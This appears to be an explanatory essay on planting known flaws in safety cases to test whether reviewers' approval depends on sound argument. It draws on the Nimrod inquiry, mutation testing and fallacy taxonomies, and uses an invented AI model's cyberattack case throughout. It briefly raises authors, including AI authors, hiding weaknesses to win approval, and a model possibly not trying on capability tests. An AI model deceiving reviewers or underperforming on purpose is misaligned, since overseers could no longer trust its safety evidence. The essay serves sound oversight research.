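# Planting Known Flaws in Safety Cases to Test Whether Reviewers' Approval Depends on Sound Argument

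## Safety cases, their review, and why approval may not mean soundness

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The broader term "assurance case" also covers arguments about security and other properties. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft, and AI developers have recently begun to write them too. A reviewer reads the case, and an authority such as a regulator or board accepts or rejects it. Seeded-flaw testing checks that review. A tester puts known defects into a safety case, gives it to reviewers, and records whether they find the defects and whether they accept the case anyway.

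Safety cases grew out of dissatisfaction with prescriptive rules. Regulators used to tell builders how to build, for instance to drill rivet holes rather than punch them (an example from Rushby's *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015)). An inspector could check that a builder had complied without asking whether the result was safe. Such rules are mostly based on past failures, so they offer little help with a new kind of machine. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and other industries followed as accidents weakened confidence in the older approach. A system now counts as unsafe until its developer has argued convincingly that it is safe.

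*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how safety cases are usually used. The developer writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a product. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to the decision-makers. A regulator may both review the case and make the decision. *Acceptance* means deciding that the case is good enough to act on, whoever makes that decision. Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, although practitioners mostly believe it does.

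### Claims, argument steps and evidence

A safety case has one top-level claim, roughly "this system is safe enough here". Narrower claims are meant to establish it together. Each of those rests on still narrower claims, down to statements that a test report or an inspection record can support directly. An argument step is the inference from the claims at one level to the claim they support at the level above.

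Two notations for drawing such arguments are in wide use. The University of York developed one of them, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in the early 1990s. Its current rules are in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association. GSN shows each claim, called a goal, as a rectangle. A parallelogram, called a strategy, describes how the lower goals support the one above. Circles, called solutions, point to items of evidence. Other shapes hold the context in which to read a claim, and the assumptions, which are statements the author deliberately leaves unsupported.

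Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the safety consultancy Adelard, is simpler than GSN. In Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a claim is a statement that a reader can assess as true or false, an argument node describes the approach to supporting it, and an evidence node refers to a document or result. The author may leave out the argument node where the approach is obvious to the intended readers. Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, considers the two notations closely related. He says they differ mostly in their shapes and the direction of their arrows, though CAE users tend to write more about why a step holds. Neither notation establishes that a claim is true, and SCSC warns that GSN only documents what an author asserts.

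The small example below shows the parts of a safety case. Both the case and its subject, an AI model called Model M, are invented.

| Label | Part | Text (invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Top claim | Model M, as deployed, cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. |
| X1 | Context | A serious cyberattack means breaking into a defended company network and shutting down its main services. "As deployed" means with a web browser, a command line and a tool for running code. |
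| A1 | Argument step | A model that fails at easier tasks with the same tools will fail at a real attack. |
| C2 | Claim | Model M failed all 40 test tasks. |
| C3 | Claim | Each of the 40 tasks is easier than a real attack. |
| C4 | Claim | Model M had the same tools in the tests as it will have in use. |
| S1 | Assumption | Model M was trying to succeed at the tasks. |
| E2 | Evidence for C2 | The log of the test runs, with a result for each task. |
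| E3 | Evidence for C3 | A written comparison of the tasks with past attacks, by three professional penetration testers. |
| E4 | Evidence for C4 | The tool lists for the test set-up and for the planned release. |

Even if the 40 tasks were a random draw from all tasks of their difficulty, a model able to do 7% of such tasks would still fail all 40 about one time in twenty (0.93^40 ≈ 0.05). C2 could therefore be true of a model with some real skill, so the argument depends heavily on C3. Most safety cases are inductive in this way, meaning that true premises make the conclusion likely but do not guarantee it. *Soundness* therefore comes in degrees. A case is sound to the extent that the evidence is as stated and each step supports the claim above it as strongly as stated.

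To tighten this, Rushby proposes that every step from claims to a higher claim should be strictly deductive, leaving all the uncertainty in the steps that start from evidence. Model M's case could take that form if its author replaced C3 with the bolder claim that any model able to carry out a serious attack with these tools would pass at least one of the 40 tasks. C1 would then follow logically from that claim, C2 and C4, and a reviewer would know to focus on whether the penetration testers' comparison can support so strong a claim. Rushby admits that nobody yet knows whether the proposal is feasible in practice. Without it, reviewers have no agreed standard for judging an inductive step too weak, and two competent reviewers may disagree about A1.

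Under SCSC's guidance, reviewers should first understand the argument, then look for structural faults such as circular reasoning or unsupported claims, then ask whether the case is explicit enough to judge. Only then should they criticise the argument by looking for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning. For example, a log entry showing that Model M solved task 17 would contradict C2. If the target server was switched off during the tests, C2 would still be true but would not support C1. Finally, reviewers should open the evidence and check that it exists and matches the claims. The early checks take little effort, and software can do some of them, but the invented case would pass them whatever the log contained.

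### Acceptance, soundness and safety

Acceptance is a decision people make, soundness is a property of the argument, and safety is a property of the system. Neither acceptance nor soundness settles whether the system is safe. If the server really was off, the case for Model M is unsound, yet the model may still be incapable of an attack. The model may also break into a network next month even if the author did everything right, because an inductive argument can be as good as such arguments get and still have a false conclusion.

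Planting a flaw in a safety case changes the argument but not the system. The test can therefore show whether reviewers would have withheld approval from a less sound argument, but it does not directly measure whether the system is dangerous.

The loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 is the best-documented example of reviewers approving an unsound safety case. The maritime reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and touched a very hot air duct, a danger that designers had introduced in stages between 1969 and 1989. The people responsible for checking the Nimrod's safety case had signed it off.

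Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces Haddon-Cave's executive summary, which describes how the safety case was approved. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the duct fire, Hazard H73, was among them. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how much it had left open. The Ministry of Defence's project team approved the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved it without reading any of them. When the project team later went through the outstanding risks, it rated H73 "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave judged that preparing the safety case with proper care would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

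Anyone who opened the reports could have found this defect by counting the open hazards. The reviewers mostly did not know what was in the document they approved, and relied on a general belief that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was "safe anyway". They would very likely have approved a considerably worse one. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave added that the crews and engineers who worked with the Nimrod had no part in the safety case, that very few of them knew it existed, and that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

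One disaster can't show how common the problem is, because nobody holds an inquiry into an unsound safety case when the aircraft happens to land safely. Haddon-Cave thought the problem extended beyond the case he investigated. He listed a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases in general, including audits that looked at process rather than substance, and noted that witnesses had made similar complaints to Lord Cullen's earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. One of them, a former railway inspector, said that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. These experienced people's views deserve weight, but nobody had counted how many safety cases were unsound.

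Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he still calls invaluable. He recommended making them shorter, writing them in-house with operators' help, and renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would stop assuming safety at the outset. In his *Nimrod Review* statement (2009), he noted that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry has since considered risk cases and rejected them.

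### Why reviewers approve unsound cases

Some of what happened with the Nimrod was plain negligence, but conscientious reviewers can also go wrong. One reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and overlook evidence that would refute it. The form of a safety case encourages this bias, because the case starts from the conclusion that the system is safe and everything else in it is there to support that conclusion. Rushby thinks the best remedy is vigorous criticism from several reviewers with different points of view, and his largest worry about safety cases is that they will seldom get it. Many experts debate an industry standard before it takes effect, whereas a safety case written for one system may have no readers except its developers and the responsible regulator.

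Length makes safety cases harder to review. Rushby describes assurance arguments as typically huge and doubts that people can assess arguments of that size reliably. Haddon-Cave has seen GSN charts yards long, and he suspected that authors padded some military cases to justify the invoice. A padded case that gives trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones leaves the reader to work out which pages matter, and a tired reader will read only some of the pages.

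The reviewer also usually knows less about the system than the author does. SCSC notes that authors skip steps in their reasoning that seem obvious to them, and that reviewers too often have to perform "industrial archaeology" to find out what the argument is. Suppose a reviewer of Model M's case has never broken into a network. She can see that three penetration testers judged the tasks easier than a real attack. If they were wrong, she probably wouldn't know, and she may not want to admit that she can't tell.

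Money can also influence reviewers. Haddon-Cave found that outside consultants tended to give the answer the customer wanted, which was that the equipment was safe. In AI, the developer often controls the terms on which outsiders review its work. According to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside assessments rely on public information, and a developer that does open its records can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result. Current practice reaches at most the first of their four proposed audit levels, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. So a reviewer of a case like Model M's might read a summary of E2 without ever seeing the log.

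All of this gives even honest authors a reason to write for approval. An author who redrafts until the reviewer stops objecting may have repaired the argument or may only have found wording that draws no objection, and the reviewer's approval doesn't show which. AI authors make this more worrying because they write fluently about anything. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, calls them "articulate and persuasive, beguiling" and lists reduced scrutiny among the drawbacks of using them. Bloomfield, a specialist in safety cases, asks on one of his slides why he himself preferred the "worse" safety report.

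He also ran a small experiment in which Google's Gemini Pro translated 285 real assurance claims into a simple logical form and back into English. About 13% of the claims (36) changed or lost meaning, including one that lost the clause "necessary to support safe operations". Newer models would probably do better, and part of the loss came from the crude logical form. But the altered claims still read like claims, and a reviewer without the originals would have had nothing to compare them with.

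### Safety cases at AI developers

AI developers have good reason to argue that a system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument, and Model M's case is a small-scale example. In their sketch of such a case, the risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more reaches one in ten million. No plausible number of test tasks could directly establish a figure like that, so developers have to argue from the test results to the figure, and a reviewer has to judge that reasoning.

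Since 2023 several developers have published safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for finding and handling severe risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, but they differ in their thresholds and in how often they require tests. A safety case, by contrast, concerns one system. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their frameworks, and outside reviewers have already examined one of Google DeepMind's safety cases. Britain's AI Security Institute began researching safety cases in 2024, and its researchers have since published templates, including one for an inability argument about cyberattacks.

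Anthropic also publishes risk reports on the dangers of its own models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists a general report from February 2026, one on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and an April update on the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview. Much like the reviewer of a safety case, a reader of such a report must decide whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

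Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older tradition of safety engineering, object that AI safety cases so far mostly begin with tests on a finished model, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design. They fear that the cases will become what Haddon-Cave called "paper safety". They also criticise one published cyber argument for placing evidence directly under a claim with no argument in between. Adelard's rules allow this where the step is obvious, so the question is whether the step from a model failing a set of tests to "no risk" is obvious. The arithmetic for Model M suggests that it is not, and a reviewer who assumed it was would miss the weakest point in the case.

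### The idea of the test

A tester prepares two versions of a safety case. The clean copy may still contain *native flaws*, which were there before the test. The other version contains a planted flaw, which the tester records in an answer key. In Model M's case, the tester might change log E2 to show a success on task 17 but leave unchanged the statement in C2 that the model failed all 40 tasks. Reviewers do not know which version they have been given. They read it as they would any other case, report the problems they find, and accept or reject it. The *detection rate* is the share of planted flaws that they identify correctly. The *acceptance difference* is the acceptance rate of the clean copies minus that of the copies with planted flaws. A high detection rate does not guarantee a large acceptance difference, because a reviewer may mention the success on task 17 in a comment and still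 accept the case. If the flaw was serious and reviewers accept both versions about equally often, their approval did not depend on the part of the argument that the tester broke. A large difference suggests that their approval did depend on that part, but it does not show that the cases they accept are sound.

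## Fault seeding in software testing and inspection

Software engineers have planted faults in programs since the early 1970s, so they have had time to learn where the method misleads. Part of the idea came from SAGE, an American air defence radar system whose operators spent whole shifts watching for aircraft that almost never appeared. The system put artificial aircraft on their screens, which kept them alert and continuously measured each operator's performance. In *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, Gerald Weinberg proposed doing the same for programmers and called it "bebugging". He thought programmers would search harder if they knew somebody else had hidden errors in their programs.

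In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM turned the idea into a way to estimate how many real faults remain, by planting a known number of faults and measuring what share the testers find. The estimate assumes that planted faults are about as hard to find as real ones. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, compares relying on this assumption to estimating how many trout live in a lake from how often anglers catch tagged chub. If chub bite more readily, the figure for trout will be wrong. A biologist could tag some trout instead, but a tester can't do the equivalent, because any real fault he could mark is one he has already found.

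### Experiments on people who read code and documents

Reviewing a safety case is mostly reading, so the most directly relevant software experiments are those in which people read material with known defects. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, used four short programs containing 34 known faults. Most of the faults were native, and the researchers seeded the rest in two of the programs. The participants were 42 advanced students and 32 professionals at NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. Each participant examined three of the programs, using a different technique on each. One technique was to read the code, work out what it did and compare that with the specification. The other two were to run the program on inputs chosen from the specification, or on inputs chosen so that every statement ran at least once.

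On average, participants found half the faults in a program, though some found none and some found all of them. The professionals found 50%, and the two groups of students found 55% and 40%, but the groups worked on partly different programs. The choice of program made a large difference. The professionals caught about 75% of the faults in a set of list-handling routines but only 28% of those in a database program. A detection rate measured with one group of readers and one text may therefore not hold for others.

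The professionals found 5.1 faults per program by reading the code, compared with 4.5 and 3.3 using the two techniques that ran it, even though the code had no comments and they were used to testing by running programs.

The professionals also thought they had found 75% of the faults, but they had found 50%. Their estimates correlated with the true share when they had been reading (0.79), but not when they had tested from the specification. So a reader's estimate of how thorough she has been is somewhat informative, but probably too high.

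Basili and Selby also distinguished between faults that participants never exposed and faults that they exposed but did not report. When participants ran the programs, their inputs made 68% of the faults visible in the output, and they reported 70% of those. Similarly, a reviewer of the invented case for Model M from the previous section might never open the log of test runs, or might open it and overlook the success on task 17.

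In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) studied inspections of requirements documents, which describe what a system should do, instead of code. These documents are closer to safety cases because nobody can run them. Forty-eight graduate students, in teams of three, inspected two specifications each. Reviewers who followed a written procedure for finding one class of fault did better than reviewers with a general checklist, who did no better than reviewers with no method. Team meetings brought no net gain, because the teams lost about as many faults in them as they discovered.

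Replications have only partly confirmed the result. *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) mentions one with professionals that agreed with it and two with students that did not. The researchers who ran the student experiments thought their students knew too little about the subject and had too much to learn at once. A pooled analysis of five experiments favoured the specialised procedures, but with wide uncertainty about how much they help.

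Laitenberger and colleagues ran their own experiment with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom, in three rounds of 20. For each round, the developer who had written the code or another very experienced developer planted defects in modules of 375 to 915 lines taken from working products. The defects had to be typical of those found in testing and undetectable by compilers and similar tools. Each developer read one module with a one-page checklist of 27 questions and another from an assigned perspective. For the perspective reading, one member of each pair of developers acted as a code analyst, working out what each function did and comparing it with the specification. The other acted as a tester, devising test cases and tracing them through the code by hand.

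On average, the pairs found between 58% and 78% of the defects, depending on the round and the method. They found more of the defects with perspectives than with the checklist in all three rounds, although the difference in one round could have been chance. The combined effect was large. Collectively, the pairs using perspectives missed at most one defect in any module, so almost every defect could be found, and whether a given pair found it depended on who was reading.

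Participants in these experiments knew that they were looking for defects, had a short text and a specification to compare it with, and worked in a setting designed for the task. A regulator reviewing several hundred pages to a deadline could easily do worse.

### Mutation testing

Hamlet in 1977, and DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward in 1978, independently developed a way to use planted faults to grade tests instead of people. In mutation testing, a tool makes one small change to a program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" or deleting a statement. The changed copy is a *mutant*, and the rule for making the change is a *mutation operator*. The tool then runs the same tests on the original and the mutant. If any test gives a different result, the tests have "killed" the mutant. After repeating this for every mutant, the tester computes a score:

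mutation score = mutants killed ÷ (mutants made − equivalent mutants)

An *equivalent mutant* differs from the original program in its text but behaves identically on every input, so no test can kill it. For example, a program might look up a stored answer before computing it. A mutant that skips the lookup may run more slowly but still give all the same answers. No general procedure can identify every equivalent mutant, so people have to inspect the surviving mutants or accept some error in the score. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (Görz, Mathis and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier estimates that 10% to 23% of mutants are equivalent.

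*Fault-Based Testing* works through an example with a small program that converts line endings between Unix, DOS and Macintosh files. Seven tests kill one of four mutants, for a score of 25%, or 33% after removing an equivalent mutant from the count. An eighth test, with a file that mixes two kinds of line ending, kills one more. It should have killed the last mutant too, but the original program had a fault of its own that made it fail on that file in exactly the same way, which hid the planted fault. One of the chapter's authors had been using the program regularly and believed it was correct.

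The usual justification for using such trivial edits to learn about real bugs has two parts. The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that real programs are nearly right, so a small textual change would correct them. The *coupling effect* is that tests good enough to catch simple faults will also catch most complicated ones, since a complicated fault amounts to several simple ones. The chapter presents both as assumptions and describes the technique as useful even to people who doubt them. It also warns against using mutants that fail almost every test, because killing them doesn't show how good the tests are.

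### Whether planted faults behave like real ones

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*, Knight and Ammann (1985) tested the assumptions behind Mills's method. They planted one simple error in each of 408 copies of 17 programs, which different people had written to the same specification. Some planted errors caused failures almost at once and others were extremely hard to expose, as was also true of the programs' native errors. This similarity supports the use of planted errors in general, but the variation in difficulty undermines any calculation that treats them all as equally easy to find. Occasionally, a planted error corrected a native one.

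Twenty years later, *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared mutants with real faults and with faults planted by hand. The 38 real faults had been found during the testing and use of Space, a European Space Agency program of about 5,900 lines. The hand-planted faults were in seven much smaller programs, where ten people had tried to make them as realistic as they could. For each program, the researchers drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests and compared the share of mutants each set caught with the share of faults it caught. In Space, the mutants were about as easy to catch as the real faults. In the smaller programs, the hand-planted faults were harder to catch than the mutants, and the researchers concluded that they were probably harder to catch than real faults too.

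The hand-planted faults were designed to be realistic but resembled real faults less than mechanical edits (mutants) did, probably partly because of how they were selected. The team that built the collection kept only faults that at least 3 and at most 350 of its tests could detect, which excluded the easy ones. Anyone who plants flaws in a safety case and discards those that seem too obvious lowers the detection rate in the same way. The comparison also has a weakness, because all the real faults came from one program and all the hand-planted ones from others, so the mutants are the only link between them.

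Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied a broader set of 357 real faults from five open-source programs. Sets of tests that killed more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, and code coverage alone did not explain this. For 73% of the real faults, the tests that caught the fault also killed mutants that the other tests missed, but 17% of the faults were not linked to any mutants in this way.

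Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, pointed out that the size of a test set confounds the link between mutation scores and real fault detection. A set of 1,000 tests will generally kill more mutants and catch more real faults than a set of ten. If researchers compare sets of different sizes, the two measures will rise together even if the mutation score adds nothing to a count of the tests. Using real faults from large C and Java programs, the team found only weak correlations once they held the number of tests fixed. Even so, the sets with the highest mutation scores caught significantly more real faults than random sets of the same size. It seems that killing more mutants is a good way to improve a set of tests, although the mutation score is a poor predictor of whether the set will catch a particular bug.

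Time may have the same effect in reviewing. A reviewer who spends three days on a safety case will probably find more planted flaws, and more native ones, than a reviewer who spends an hour. If reviewers' scores on planted flaws correlated with their scores on native flaws, a tester would still have to check that the planted-flaw scores gave more information than the hours each reviewer spent.

Language models can now write the faults. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Study on Using Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, found that model-written mutants were more varied than rule-based ones and behaved more like real bugs, but more of them failed to compile and more were equivalent to the original program. Today's models are far stronger, so compile failures are probably much rarer now. Equivalent mutants may be more persistent, since it is easy to accidentally write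 a plausible change that leaves the program's behavior the same.

### Planting defects to test a checker

The same technique can test a tool that looks for defects in other programs. The tester plants a defect that the tool is supposed to report, runs the tool, and checks whether the tool reports it. The muSE project planted data leaks in Android apps to test leak detectors. Another project, MASC, planted misuses of cryptography to test nine detectors and found 19 previously undocumented flaws in them. This is the closest equivalent in software to testing a reviewer, because the tool evaluates someone else's work.

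Görz and colleagues applied mutation to fuzzers, which are tools that feed a program strange inputs and check for crashes. They planted 141,278 mutations in seven programs. The best fuzzer ran the changed code for 31% of them and detected 28% of those, or 8.8% overall. The fuzzer would not necessarily miss 91% of real bugs, because some mutants behaved the same as the original program and many others changed what the program did without making it crash, which a fuzzer that checks only for crashes can't detect. The researchers recommend the rate as a relative measure for comparing fuzzers. They also found that 71 of 100 recent publicly listed security vulnerabilities matched one of their mutation patterns, so the planted faults were not far-fetched.

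A programmer can also plant the defects in the checker itself. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, did this to a program he had written to check packages of evidence behind published claims. An outside engineer had shown that the program would pass a package with false headline numbers, because it recomputed them from an empty file, found no mismatch, and reported success. Hill adopted the engineer's fix, then disabled the program's 112 refusal statements one at a time and ran all his tests after each change. The tests missed 75 of the 112 changes. They detected the other 37, but only 10 of those were caught by the 16 tampered packages he had built to prove that the program could refuse.

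He then repaired four more holes he had found by hand and added tests for them, but his tests still detected only 37 of the original 112 deletions. The figure rose only when he wrote a test for each refusal in turn, reaching 112 out of a total that had by then grown to 119. This is one man's measurement of his own program, and the percentages may not hold elsewhere. But a review board could be in the same position, with a long list of things it checks for and no record of most of them ever leading to a rejection.

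### What changes when the object is an argument

A tester can alter a safety case one line at a time, much as a mutation tool alters a program, but it is harder to tell whether the alteration mattered. She can run both versions of a program and compare the outputs, but she can't run a safety case. Suppose the case for Model M says that three professional penetration testers compared the tasks with real attacks, and she changes them to three of the developer's interns. Only a reader can notice the difference, and Basili and Selby's readers found anywhere from none of the faults to all of them. One reader's failure to report a flaw therefore proves little about either the flaw or the review, so the tester needs several readers for each flaw.

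Someone who plants flaws in a safety case for human reviewers also loses the scale that makes mutation testing attractive. Görz and colleagues needed about four years of processor time per fuzzer to test their mutations, which is practical when many processors share the work, but a person can read a given case for the first time only once. Laitenberger and colleagues had to give their developers a different module for each session because the developers would have remembered the defects in the first. An AI reviewer can start afresh with every copy, which restores the scale, but a safety case still produces no output to compare.

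A safety case also has no specification that sets out what its steps should be. A fault in a program is a departure from what the program should do, and somebody has usually written that down. Even then, people disagree about what counts as a fault. Basili and Selby left out some of the more controversial faults in one of their programs, and Laitenberger and colleagues had to decide whether unexpected reports from their developers were true defects. In a safety case, if the tester deletes A1, the step from easier tasks to a real attack, one expert will call that a gap in the argument, and another will think the step too obvious to need writing down.

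The tester could avoid such disputes by planting only flaws that nobody would defend, such as a log that contradicts the claim it is cited to support. She would then have a reliable answer key, but she might end up measuring how well reviewers proofread. The hard part of reviewing Model M's case is deciding whether 40 failed tasks are enough evidence about a real attack, and competent people disagree about that.

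Equivalent mutants also have a counterpart in safety cases, though a less clear-cut one. Suppose the tester changes 40 tasks to 39 throughout the case. A model able to do 7% of such tasks would fail all 39 about 5.9% of the time, against 5.5% for 40, so the argument is practically as strong as before, and a reviewer who accepts it should not be marked as having missed a flaw. If the tester cuts the number to ten, the same model would fail them all nearly half the time (0.93^10 ≈ 0.48), and the evidence is close to worthless. A program mutant is either equivalent or not, even if nobody can tell which, but a change to an argument can fall anywhere between harmless and fatal, so the answer key has to record how much damage each change does.

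That damage also depends on the rest of the case. If the case for Model M reported that a separate team had spent a month trying to get the model into a defended network and failed, losing some of the 40 tasks would matter much less. The tester can't judge how much damage a flaw does from the altered sentence alone, just as she can't tell from one deleted line whether a program had another way to reach the same answer.

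Some changes meant as flaws make the argument better. A tester might soften the top claim from "cannot carry out a serious cyberattack" to "is unlikely to carry out a serious cyberattack", hoping that reviewers will object to the vagueness. The new claim may be too weak to justify releasing the model, but 40 failures support it better than they supported the original. Similarly, some of the errors that Knight and Ammann planted corrected native ones.

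Native flaws, those already in the safety case, can also make the results misleading. A reviewer who finds A1 unconvincing may reject the case before reaching the altered log, and her rejection will look as if she caught the planted flaw. This is less of a problem in mutation testing, where the tool compares each mutant with the original and can ignore failures they share. Someone testing a safety case review has to ask reviewers for their reasons as well as their verdicts, and have other reviewers read the unaltered copy.

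Small edits also have different effects in prose than in code. A compiler rejects malformed mutants, including 8.4% of those Andrews and colleagues generated, and a valid edit takes effect wherever the program uses the altered line. A safety case has no compiler, and it may state the same fact in a claim, a summary and an appendix. If the tester changes only one of these, she introduces a contradiction that a careful reader can catch without knowing anything about cyberattacks. To plant a flaw in the reasoning itself, she has to change every mention consistently, which no simple rule can do.

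The competent programmer hypothesis may not apply to safety cases either. It assumes that a program as written is a small edit away from being correct, and how far this is true of safety cases is unknown. It was not true of the Nimrod safety case, which was unfinished.

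## Choosing which flaws to plant

Planted flaws should resemble the flaws in real safety cases, so a tester should start by collecting examples from published reviews. If she invents flaws instead, she will probably plant the mistakes that come most easily to mind. Published reviews are the best evidence of what goes wrong, but they are biased too, because they contain only flaws that somebody noticed.

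### Fallacies in three industrial safety cases

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, set out to check whether faulty reasoning was common in safety arguments. They found eight publicly available arguments and chose three that readers without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers read each argument independently, highlighted any reasoning they thought faulty and noted why. They then pooled their notes and agreed which problems were fallacies.

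One case supported a plan by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, to let aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them. In nine pages of GSN diagrams, reader A marked 15 fallacies and reader B marked 18, for a combined total of 29. The most common problem was evidence that did not bear on the claim above it, which occurred 16 times. For example, EUROCONTROL offered four premises for the claim that it had enough evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid. Only one concerned validity, while the other three stated that various parts of the training programme had been specified.

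The second case was for a radioactive waste store in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland. The store has to meet its safety requirements for ten million years. Both readers found this 22-page case the most convincing of the three. Reader B marked nothing. Reader A marked three fallacies, but the two readers later agreed that one of these was valid reasoning, which left two. Greenwell and colleagues also noted that the case gave no evidence for its claim that uncertainties had been treated conservatively.

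The third case was a preliminary study for managing Europe's airspace as a whole. In just two pages of diagrams, reader A marked ten fallacies and reader B marked eight, making 14 different ones in all. Both noticed that one argument inferred the safety of the whole airspace from the safety of each region, without considering what happens when controllers hand aircraft over from one region to the next.

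The readers agreed on 45 fallacies, but by subtraction, both had independently marked only eight of them. So little overlap suggests that there were others neither reader saw, and capture–recapture can estimate how many. Part of the difference between the readers arose because EUROCONTROL used one inference repeatedly and reader A stopped marking it after the first few instances. That inference produced all but one of the 16 irrelevant-evidence fallacies, and counting it once reduces the total from 45 to 31. But the readers also disagreed about substance. Each found two instances of misleading language in the EUROCONTROL case, and none of them were the same.

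Some of the 45 may not be flaws in the full documents. The readers looked only at the diagrams for the two air traffic cases, and evidence missing from a diagram may have been in the surrounding text. Both cases were also preliminary. The readers judged only the form of the arguments, so the counts don't show how much any of these fallacies mattered.

Greenwell and colleagues then compared five general lists of fallacies, each with 32 to 107 entries. They removed the fallacies they thought unlikely in a safety case and merged the rest into 33 fallacies in eight groups.

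| Group | Number of fallacies | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 2 | The author assumes the claim while arguing for it, or defines a term so that the claim is trivially true. |
| Diversionary arguments | 2 | Irrelevant material distracts the reader from a weakly supported claim. |
| Fallacious appeals | 6 | The author relies on an irrelevant authority, custom or comparison. |
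| Mathematical fallacies | 5 | The author misuses probability or statistics, for instance by relying on too small a sample. |
| Unsupported assertions | 3 | The author states a claim without evidence. |
| Anecdotal arguments | 5 | The author shows that a claim holds in some circumstances but not that it holds in general. |
| Omission of key evidence | 5 | Something the argument needs is missing, such as an account of how the parts interact. |
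| Linguistic fallacies | 5 | Vague or ambiguous wording leads the reader to an unwarranted conclusion. |

The table groups fallacies by the kind of argument in which they tend to occur, so an engineer reviewing a statistical argument can check it against the mathematical group without learning all 33 fallacies. A tester who finds a statistical step in her clean copy can pick a mathematical fallacy from the table to plant there. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials with students and professional engineers to see whether the taxonomy helped reviewers identify fallacious arguments.

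Greenwell and colleagues also left out emotional appeals and deliberate deception because they assumed that safety arguments contain neither. BAE Systems' silence about the open hazards in the Nimrod safety case shows that deception does happen. They also excluded "style over substance", which is close to Bloomfield's worry about fluent AI authors.

The omission matters because an author writing for approval leaves different flaws from a careless one. A careless author may leave a gap anywhere, often with a contradiction that reveals it, while an author who knows about a weakness can put it where reviewers seldom look and make the rest of the document consistent with it. A test built only from the 33 fallacies would mostly measure how well reviewers catch honest mistakes, so a review board could do well on it and still miss flaws that an author has deliberately hidden.

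### Defeaters as a source of flaws

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) covers more than faulty reasoning. The team searched two decades of papers for safety arguments with published defeaters and added their own work on small drones, which gave them six arguments from ten papers. They sorted the defeaters into seven categories: logical fallacies, operating context, validity of the evidence, requirements, system structure, adversaries and uncertainty. For example, an uncalibrated battery monitor casts doubt on the claim that a drone's battery will last the flight, as does a lack of turbulence in testing on a claimed maximum safe wind speed.

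The adversarial category covers people who attack the system, such as somebody jamming the drone's radio, rather than authors who mislead a reviewer, so it does not add the deception that Greenwell and colleagues left out.

Most of these defeaters are things that could go wrong in the world. Such a possibility makes a safety case flawed only if the author needed to address it and didn't. To plant this kind of flaw, the tester needs a clean copy that does address the possibility. For example, she might take a battery safety case that includes a calibration record and remove the record.

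Labels for flaws can also be unreliable. Gohar and colleagues illustrate the gambler's fallacy with the argument that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went without problems. But 100 safe flights are evidence of reliability, even if they aren't enough, so another expert might call this a hasty generalisation or no fallacy at all. A tester who scores reviewers on naming the right fallacy will often run into such disputes. She would do better to record exactly what she changed and why it matters.

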